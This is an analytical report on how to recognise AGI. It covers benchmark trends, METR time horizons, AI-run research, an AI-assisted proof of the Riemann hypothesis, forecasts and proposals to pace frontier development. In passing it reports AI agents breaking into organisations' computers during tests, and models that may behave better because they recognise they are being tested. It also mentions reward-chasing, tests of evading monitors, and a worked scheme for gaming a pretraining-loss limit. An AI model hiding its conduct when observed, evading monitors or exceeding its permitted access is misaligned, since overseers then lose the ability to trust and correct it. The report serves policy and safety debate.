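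Part of that rise may come from corrections to the test. Epoch AI published the revised set in June 2026 to fix errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. A right answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, so the early scores may have been too low. These errors could not account for most of the climb from 5 to 97.6 percent.

Tier 4 does well on the first two conditions, since an outside organisation published it and ran the tests. It does worse on the third, because a program can check its answers, which is the kind of problem that suits reinforcement learning best, and because OpenAI commissioned the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems. Its link to a definition of AGI is weaker still. On the ten-part scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics when most Tier 4 problems were still unsolved by any model, so by that definition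 the rise in Tier 4 scores brought AI no closer to AGI.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near zero to near saturation in under six months. A benchmark that saturates this quickly can't be used to compare the next models. If people agree to treat a certain score as a sign of AGI, a model may also reach it before they have worked out what it would mean.

### The length of task a model can finish

METR's time horizon is meant to avoid this problem, because the scale has no maximum score. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model usually succeeds on short tasks and fails on long ones. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

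p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the work by how long a person would take, and the model may take much less time.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
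| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR's correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In the January data, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019.

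An employer would want a model to succeed more than half the time, so METR also reports an 80 percent horizon. Solving the formula for p = 0.8 gives t = h × 4^(−1/b). With an illustrative b of 0.86, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours has an 80 percent horizon of about 3.2 hours. At 99 percent reliability the same curve gives less than five minutes, though a fitted curve is unreliable that far from its middle. The 80 percent horizon has also been growing quickly. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated its doubling time at 4.2 months.

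METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long. If a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, METR can't estimate the task length at which the model's success rate would fall to half. A working month is about 160 hours, a little over three doublings beyond 16, so on recent trends models would reach it in roughly a year. To confirm that, METR would have to pay skilled people to spend months on longer tasks.

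Time horizons are more relevant than mathematics scores to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, since much paid work consists of long tasks. METR, which measures time horizons, is independent of the developers, and a varied set of long tasks is harder to train for than a set of short questions. But nobody has set a horizon that would count as AGI. Each test also starts afresh with written instructions, so a model could reach a one-month horizon without being able to remember anything it learned once the month was over.

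### AI doing AI research

In October 2025 OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. On September 6, 2026, in *Research acceleration*, it announced that it had one, which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI deserves some credit for setting a date so far ahead, which few markers have, but it also judged the result by its own measurements. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

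Anthropic publishes an automation index, which measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". It rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. People supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Outsiders can't tell how much of the rise comes from better models and how much from staff becoming more willing to delegate.

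Even taken at face value, 26 percent has a limited effect on speed. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast, and the steps follow one another, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If Claude's share of the work (f) is 26 percent, the speedup factor can't exceed 1.35, even if that share takes no time at all. The limit rises to 5 at 80 percent and 20 at 95 percent. Most of the speedup comes from automating the last part of the work, which is likely to be the hardest to check.

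Independent tests are rare. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Two cases with a model older than Astra are weak evidence, but they are what one would expect if AI has automated the checkable part of research first.

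Automating AI research doesn't fit any of the usual definitions of AGI very well, because a system could do it and still be unable to run a shop. People watch for it because of what might follow. Developers can also train systems to do it directly, and they have strong reason to.

### Economic effects

Since the Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, the economy seems a natural place to look for it. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in September 2026. Revenue shows that customers find the product worth its price, but not that it outperforms the people who do their work, since customers also spend heavily on tools such as spreadsheets.

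Employment data are more relevant. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The opening words of the paper's title, *No Widespread Displacement*, fairly describe the rest of the labour market.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. McKinsey's survey of August 2026 found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 percent.

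Economic markers are the hardest to fake, and outsiders can measure most of them. But companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, so AGI could exist for some time before it appeared in the statistics. A large fall in employment across all desk work would therefore be strong evidence that the Charter's definition had been met, while the lack of such a fall is only weak evidence that it hasn't been.

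### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard smooth estimate gives 78,628, about 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to a large number x stays below (√x × ln x) / (8π), which is about 550 at one million.

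Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, rather than an ordinary paper. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step against basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written kernels in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

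A valid proof can prove the wrong statement. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the result on the first day, but warned that one has to make sure Lean is proving the intended statement. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers checked this within a day. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, which experts had already vetted. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

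unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that all 175,187 modules passed and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The result also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not every broader version.

It is therefore very hard to doubt that the theorem is true. Mathematicians are much less far along in understanding why.

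| Version | Length | State at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean code | about 17 million lines | Accepted by several independent checkers |
| Readable Lean version | about 300,000 lines | Passed independent computer checks |
| Compact Lean version | about 76,000 lines | Passed independent computer checks |
| Michael Rubinstein's exposition | 265 pages | Incomplete |
| Two long written reconstructions | 1,155 and 1,687 pages | No full independent human review |

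Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic made the two shorter programs with Claude in five days. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, checked the compact one. It adds that Alpöge was joking when he said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, a figure newspapers had repeated. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes the long reconstructions, which AI did much to prepare, and reports that nobody had documented a fundamental error.

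On December 2 the mathematician Olga Holtz published *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), a short derivation meant for people to read, but it leaves a key arithmetic bound unproved. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

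### What the proof shows about general intelligence

Two days after the announcement, Elon Musk claimed that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that his post named no model and gave no specific evidence. NDTV notes that neither AGI nor superintelligence has a threshold that everyone accepts, so the claim is hard to test.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that AI's success at the AIME in late 2024 already showed that it had exceeded the raw cognitive demands of everyday engineering and business. He thinks the Riemann proof takes it past those of nearly every major human field. Other fields still needed context and know-how, he wrote, but "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck" (Hindustan Times, *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*).

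If Wang is right about the bottleneck, the proof is a worse marker of AGI. If models had enough raw intelligence for most business work in 2024 and still couldn't do most of it in 2026, their ability to do it also depends on something else, which proving a harder theorem doesn't measure. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that AI could solve the hardest mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

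The strongest case for the proof as a marker is that people had named it beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky called it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI that is asked to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing material to do so. But Bostrom uses the story to show what a machine might do in pursuit of a harmless-looking goal, not to set the proof as a threshold for general intelligence, and another hard problem would work as well.

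The date surprised people. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had speculated in October that people and AI might find a proof around 2050. Expert forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of Clay's Millennium problems by the end of the year. They badly underestimated AI in mathematics, which is a good reason to distrust similar forecasts about mathematics but a weaker reason to distrust forecasts about bookkeeping.

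Outsiders can check the proof, but they can't check how much Claude contributed to it. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Alpöge said he guided the AI before it began to leave him in awe. He had prepared for this problem since his student days. *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (Hindustan Times) reports that he has not revealed his prompts or how much compute he used, and concludes that Claude did not work autonomously. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". The division of labour matters because the Charter's definition requires high autonomy. The proof would be a far more impressive result for Claude if an amateur could have got it from the same model with a one-line prompt.

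Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, may produce a second proof without any AI. He released an incomplete draft of about 900 pages on the same day, after almost 12 years of work. His former thesis adviser at Stanford found it credible and without major gaps. If the proof holds up, it will show that one determined person could solve the problem without superhuman intelligence, although Claude was much faster.

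It is also unclear how original the AI's proof is. In March Tao had said that a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, argues that no new type was needed, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. He compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search that Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, though he says he is not a mathematician and his comparison comes from automatic analysis of the text. The proof may still contain a new connection, since Rubinstein's account links the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions in a way that surprised people. If that connection turns out to be new and fruitful, the proof would have a good claim to count as a "revolutionary discovery", which Chen and colleagues put in their highest tier.

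Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, makes a different comparison, to Move 37, which astonished Go players when DeepMind's AlphaGo played it in 2016. The comparison is apt, but it weakens Musk's case because AlphaGo could only play Go. Claude can do many other things, but we know that from other evidence.

Selection also weakens the evidence from any single achievement. In September OpenAI used a powerful model and millions of dollars of compute on a group of famous problems. If a company tries 20 problems and has a 10 percent chance of solving each, it has an 88 percent chance of solving at least one, and the public hears mostly about the successes. Developers cannot train a model on the solution to an unsolved problem, which rules out the crudest form of training to the test. But they can still train it for mathematics in general, and a proof checker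 like Lean is an almost ideal source of reward.

### Declarations and the Microsoft clause

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, Greg Brockman spoke of an "AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, made his own declaration that month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has dismissed the term AGI as irrelevant marketing.

A declaration by a company's leader meets none of the four conditions. Brockman sells the models and Huang sells the chips that run them, so both would have reasons to say this whether or not it was true, which puts the ratio in the formula close to one. Staff can also be sincerely mistaken. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that OpenAI employees claimed in 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, when it had only found published solutions that the keeper of the list had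 missed. Alpöge's announcement was much stronger evidence because he released something that strangers could check.

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, its licence covered only technology short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. This was meant to keep the most powerful systems under the control of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, but it also let OpenAI deny its largest investor access to its best technology by declaring that it had built AGI. The Information later reported that the companies had agreed to define AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits.

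That test is clear, and outsiders could in principle audit it, but it has little to do with intelligence. A mediocre chatbot might pass with enough advertising, and a brilliant system would fail if OpenAI gave it away. In October 2025 the companies changed the terms again. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft kept rights to the technology until 2032 even if the panel agreed. The panel dealt with the conflict of interest, but its members would still have had to choose a definition of AGI. The companies have since removed AGI as a trigger.

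Both companies had expert staff, expensive lawyers and strong reasons to get the wording right. They tried using a board's judgement, a profit figure and a panel to determine whether AGI had been reached, but eventually preferred a contract that didn't depend on the term.

### Cotra's case for separate milestones

Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who analysed OpenAI's loss curve for METR, would also stop using the term "AGI". At the start of 2026 the writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, because the model couldn't yet, for example, run a vending machine profitably. She thinks AI agents lag behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, and that better prompts won't fix this. But she didn't find the dispute very interesting. She thinks people are tempted to weaken the definition of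 AGI because current models are already "pretty general and pretty intelligent", and that people can agree on a phrase like "virtually all cognitive tasks" while imagining very different machines.

She prefers to ask when a concrete state of the world will come about. Different purposes call for different milestones. She uses a self-sufficient AI population, meaning a set of AI systems, with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died.

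AI systems that could maintain and expand themselves would be easy to distinguish from systems that only scored well on benchmarks. To stay running, they would have to repair the power grid and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient, but eventually they would need to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build power plants. Later they would have to replace materials that ran out and cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry.

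The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. If AI could run every power plant but people still did the work, the AI population would not be self-sufficient. Cotra considers this an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate quickly once they can, and anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future. She thinks the milestone is more likely than not within ten years, and suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast absurd, though they could have accepted a vaguer one.

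Cotra's milestone does well on most of the conditions. She stated it in advance, and no developer could reach it by training on a test. Outsiders could watch the robots and factories spread, but they could never run the decisive experiment, and she expects a period in which nobody is sure whether the few remaining human workers are essential. The milestone would also come too late for many purposes. A system could satisfy the Charter's definition and put most office workers out of a job long before robots could build a chip factory by themselves. Anyone concerned with employment needs an earlier milestone, such as AI that does a whole occupation for a year without help.

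### Markers that could reveal a missing ingredient

Even if a system passed all of these tests, the results might not show whether more of the same training produced it. The useful observations are those that should differ depending on whether the training method lacks something AGI requires.

Long jobs offer one test of whether scaling alone is enough. Testers could give agents jobs of increasing length and record how much text each job generates. If a lack of lasting learning is the real obstacle, success should drop once a job no longer fits in the model's context, and new models should handle longer jobs only to the extent that their context has grown. If scaling alone is enough, stronger models should keep succeeding on jobs that don't fit, by taking better notes.

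The six-month trial of learning on the job would be even more informative if an employer ran it on several generations of models, with the same tools and note-taking system each time. If progress is continuous, later generations should improve more between the first month and the last, because a better model makes better use of its notes. If each generation starts out better but none improves much during the trial, until a model with a new way of updating its parameters does, then the new method supplied what earlier models lacked.

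Developers could also remove parts of a successful system to see which ones its abilities depend on. ARC Prize did a simple version of this when it ran Astra with and without stored reasoning. If a future system could do most jobs, its developer could switch off the newest part of the design and measure how much ability remained. A drop to the previous generation's level would suggest that AGI had depended on that part, while a loss of a few points would suggest that it was useful but not essential.

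All of this requires knowing what went into the system, which the companies keep secret. They could solve this without publishing their methods. Before a large training run, a developer could give an outside evaluator a forecast of how well the model will do on long tasks if only the scale of training changes. The evaluator would later compare the forecast with the result and check privately whether anything else had changed. A series of accurate forecasts, up to a model that could hold down most jobs, would be very good evidence that pretraining and its familiar additions were enough.

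## How the belief that AGI is near changes which risks get attention

A government that expects AGI in two years has reason to prepare for different dangers than one that expects it in forty. The belief that AGI is near can therefore change what people do long before anyone knows whether it is true. How many people hold this belief depends on who is asked and how they define AGI.

### Who expects AGI soon

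The earliest dates come from the companies. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning, among other things, systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which is sceptical of the forecast, describes it as the only official one from an AI company. In his later interview with Patel, Amodei said such systems were "just a few years away", which is easier to defend. OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a target rather than a forecast.

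Forecasts from outside the companies have later dates and stricter definitions. For the AI Impacts survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, if science continued without major disruption. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts, and a group of "superforecasters" with strong records, when AI would outdo the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, forecast two kinds of general AI, each defined by a list of tests.

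| Who | When | What they forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 users | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, whose tests include an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 users | July 2026 | General AI, whose tests include assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2,778 researchers | 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
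| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI better in every non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 |

The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80 percent. Combining the two medians gives a rough estimate of a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be better than humans at every task by 2027. Someone who accepts their answers has reason to take the possibility of early AGI seriously, but not to expect it.

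Surveys of the public seldom use comparable definitions. In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey of American adults, the median forecast was that sentient AI was five years away, but an AI could have either sentience or the ability to do most jobs without the other.

Company leaders' commercial interests are a reason to discount their dates, but the outside experts have made mistakes too. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The surveys also predate METR's investigation of Anthropic in November 2026. METR found that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty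 range as 1.3 to 3 times and says the finding moved many people toward shorter timelines. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI's help with the research, but outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence.

### How a shorter timeline changes priorities

Suppose a research project will take six years to produce usable results, and those results will be worthless if AGI comes first. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving within six years, the project has a 90 percent chance of finishing in time. That falls to 50 percent if AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by then.

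A one-year project is much less likely to finish too late. If the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, the project finishes in time with probability 0.98 under the longer timeline and 0.89 under the shorter one. A funder with the longer timeline should choose the six-year project if it promises at least 9 percent more benefit than the one-year project, while a funder with the shorter timeline should require at least 78 percent more. Short timelines therefore favour work that produces results soon, such as better monitoring of today's models, over a theory that may take a decade to mature. Even under the shorter timeline, though, a six-year project with twice the benefit is still the better choice.

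The belief has a bigger effect on which danger seems most important. Between the two cases, the chance that someone will need a way to control AGI within six years rises from 10 to 50 percent, while the harm that a biased hiring program will do next year stays the same. A person dividing a fixed budget between the two problems would move money toward controlling AGI without caring any less about biased hiring.

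The belief that AGI is near draws particular attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. If this became fast enough, people might have months rather than years to notice and correct a mistake. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. This is partly why people who take short timelines seriously put so much effort into getting outside evaluators access to those companies.

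The belief that AGI is near can lead one person to want a slowdown and another to want to race. In an invented example, they disagree about how likely a company is to build AGI first if it slows down. The company thinks that if a careless rival builds AGI first, the chance of disaster is 30 percent. If the company races, it has a 60 percent chance of being first, but it must cut corners, so its own AGI has a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster. The overall risk is then 27 percent. If it slows down and works carefully, the risk from its own AGI drops to 10 percent. With a 40 percent chance of still being first, the overall risk is 22 percent, so slowing down is better. With only a 10 percent chance of being first, the overall risk is 28 percent, so racing is slightly better.

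So the length of the lead matters, as does how much the extra time improves safety. Anthropic acted on the argument for keeping up in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause if it could not keep its models safe. Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The article's author, a critic of the company, accepts the logic and finds that more worrying than a broken promise. In the example above, every company could have good reasons to race, but if they all did, the risk would be higher than if they had agreed to slow down.

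### Whether extreme risks crowd out present ones

Critics often say that talk of AGI and extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, such as discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, reports three preregistered survey experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They then said how much various risks worried them.

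Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. They still worried much more about the immediate harms. A comparison between two groups of a thousand people will usually detect a shift of about an eighth of a standard deviation, so experiments of this size would probably have detected a large distraction effect.

The experiments refute the claim that extreme risks drive present harms out of people's minds, but they can't rule out crowding out in institutions. A person who worries about one thing can still worry about another, while a parliament has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. Reading some headlines is also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

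The evidence about institutions is thinner. In a 2023 essay, Erich Grunewald looked at policy, online search interest, fundraising, and the social media followings of people who work on present harms. He found no sign that they had lost out during that year's surge of attention to extinction risk. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, found that published safety research dealt largely with practical problems in existing systems. Neither study can show whether work on present harms would have grown even faster without the talk of AGI.

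Two government decisions look more like crowding out, but neither shows that a belief in AGI pushed present harms aside. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The new name reflected a turn toward national security. In July 2026 the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay had much to do with late technical standards and complaints from business, and the law that postponed the rules also added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery.

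More directly, protections against ordinary harms could be bargained away if Congress passes a bill about extreme risks that also stops the states from making their own AI rules. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, accused the company of sharing a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law. In November Amodei wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and should leave existing liability for harm intact. Whether a bill removes these protections depends on its text, so people who fear this outcome can check for it.

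Inside the companies, safety work of every kind competes mainly with work on making models more capable. Anthropic measured its own use of compute for a week in July 2026 and found that about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute went to safety, according to Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*. The share was about 12 percent for research that AI itself directed. These figures cover only one week at one company, but they show safety receiving a small share of research compute even where the company's leader thinks AGI is a few years away.

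### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the belief in imminent AGI leads to bad policy even if it distracts nobody. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They treat inventing a method, building products that use it, and adopting those products as separate stages, each with its own speed. A laboratory breakthrough does little to speed up adoption at a hospital, which must still test the product, train its staff and decide who is liable for errors.

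Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that a very capable system can do only what its owners let it do, and that people already control powerful machines through audits, monitoring and devices that shut them down when something goes wrong. They think the best defence is resilience, which means strengthening the many institutions that would have to absorb a shock, such as those responsible for computer security and public health. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few licensed companies, because this concentrates power and leaves everyone dependent on those companies' competence.

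The slow adoption they describe is easy to see in the economic data of 2026. It has less bearing on recursive self-improvement, because an AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or other institutions to adopt AI. Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project replied with this argument in 2025, and METR's finding about Anthropic strengthens it. However, the doubled speed applies to well-specified tasks, and a company can keep improving its models at those for a long time before they can run a hospital.

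Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay with people from the AI Futures Project for the magazine *Asterisk*. The two camps agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until something like strong AGI arrived, but not afterwards. They also agreed on several policies, including more transparency from AI companies. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when such AI will arrive, and better evidence could reduce it.

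Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a goal in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They think the word creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things, disguises choices about values as a technical target, and lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for. They recommend specific and more varied goals, and more say for people outside the field.

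This is good advice for a research funder, but it doesn't remove the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic will keep building the most general systems they can, whatever goals other researchers choose. A person could agree with Blili-Hamelin and colleagues that AGI is a poor goal and still think someone will reach it soon. The people who argued over pacing in 2026 did follow part of the advice, since they proposed limits on measurable things, which don't require anyone to decide whether a system is AGI.

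### The call to pace the frontier

"Pacing" means limiting the speed of frontier AI development until safeguards catch up. In his September 12, 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating within the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Globes reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the call. Amodei said his plan would not sacrifice America's lead in AI.

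In his second essay, on November 30, he wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment with human values. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to this work and was adding more than 100. The first group came mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, so here the concern about AGI took people away from making models more capable, not from work on present harms.

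Amodei also proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, independent tests, employee-level access for evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and measures to control the pace. The law would let regulators block a company from training a model, using it internally, or selling it. He rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

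That summer, AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real organisations' computers during tests. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 could support evaluators and better security because of those break-ins alone, so the popularity of pacing in 2026 doesn't show how many people expect AGI soon. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the six-week delay. The delay is therefore a better example of beliefs about the future influencing a decision, although there are also ordinary commercial reasons to protect a model from theft.

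### Different brakes for different engines

In November, Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies agree on a level of pretraining loss that none of them will go below until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They might, for instance, first have to develop a successor to today's monitoring of chains of thought. He focuses on pretraining because he thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from it. He expects alignment checks to work less well as losses fall, and models to get better at noticing when they are being tested. He also thinks AI will help with safety research, but probably not fast enough to keep up with the advances it could bring to pretraining. PYMNTS notes that he named neither a first limit nor a date.

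Kaplan answered for Anthropic on December 4. He shares the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he thinks loss sets a minimum on what a model can do, not a maximum. By OpenAI's own figures, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. He also expects companies to game any measure that becomes a target.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the objection that limiting pretraining could make models less safe. A company that couldn't improve its pretraining might put more reinforcement learning on top of a smaller base model, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong aims. IT之家 gives supporting figures from Anthropic's automated measure of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Four recent models, ordered from the smallest pretrained model to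 the largest, scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67. But Kaplan concedes that larger models are also more aware of being in a test. If Pachocki is right about that awareness, part of the improvement could come from models behaving better because they recognise the test.

Kaplan would combine several measures instead of relying on one limit. These include an index of what finished models can do, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a record of how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check them. A drawback of the index is that a company can apply it only after building a model. A limit on loss could stop a training run before it begins, because developers can forecast the loss.

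*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, examines the simplest version of Pachocki's idea, a ban of some months on training any model with a lower loss than today's best. It points out that a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable and yet have an infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to tokens that occur. Auditors would notice that, but a subtler trick might escape them. A developer could train a model to give a probability of one in a billion to a few harmless tokens that together make up one in every 400 tokens of text. Each occurrence adds ln(10^9), or about 20.7, to the total loss, which raises the average by roughly 0.05. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then score 0.75 and pass a limit set between the two.

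Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit held, and could use them all at once if it ended. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown told investors that such gains accumulate. If a year under the limit quadrupled effective compute, the first company to abandon the limit could train as if it had four times its chips. Another worry is that today's base models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build its successors despite the limit. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because even a temporary slowdown gains time, and companies could tighten a weak standard later.

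Others would limit the inputs to AI development. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Westover and Nathan Sheffield suggest restricting the compute that companies spend on improving AI, at any stage of training. Their definition is deliberately too broad, because companies would relabel their work to get around a narrow one.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Where it assumes new ability comes from |
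|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | Pretraining loss | Pretraining; later training draws the ability out |
| Kaplan | What finished models can do, and how much AI speeds up research | Pretraining and reinforcement learning together |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of the newest models to build the next ones | AI's own contribution to research |
| Westover and Sheffield | Compute for capabilities work | Compute, at any stage |
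| Larsen and colleagues | Loss, along with the discovery of better pretraining methods | Research ideas as well as scale |

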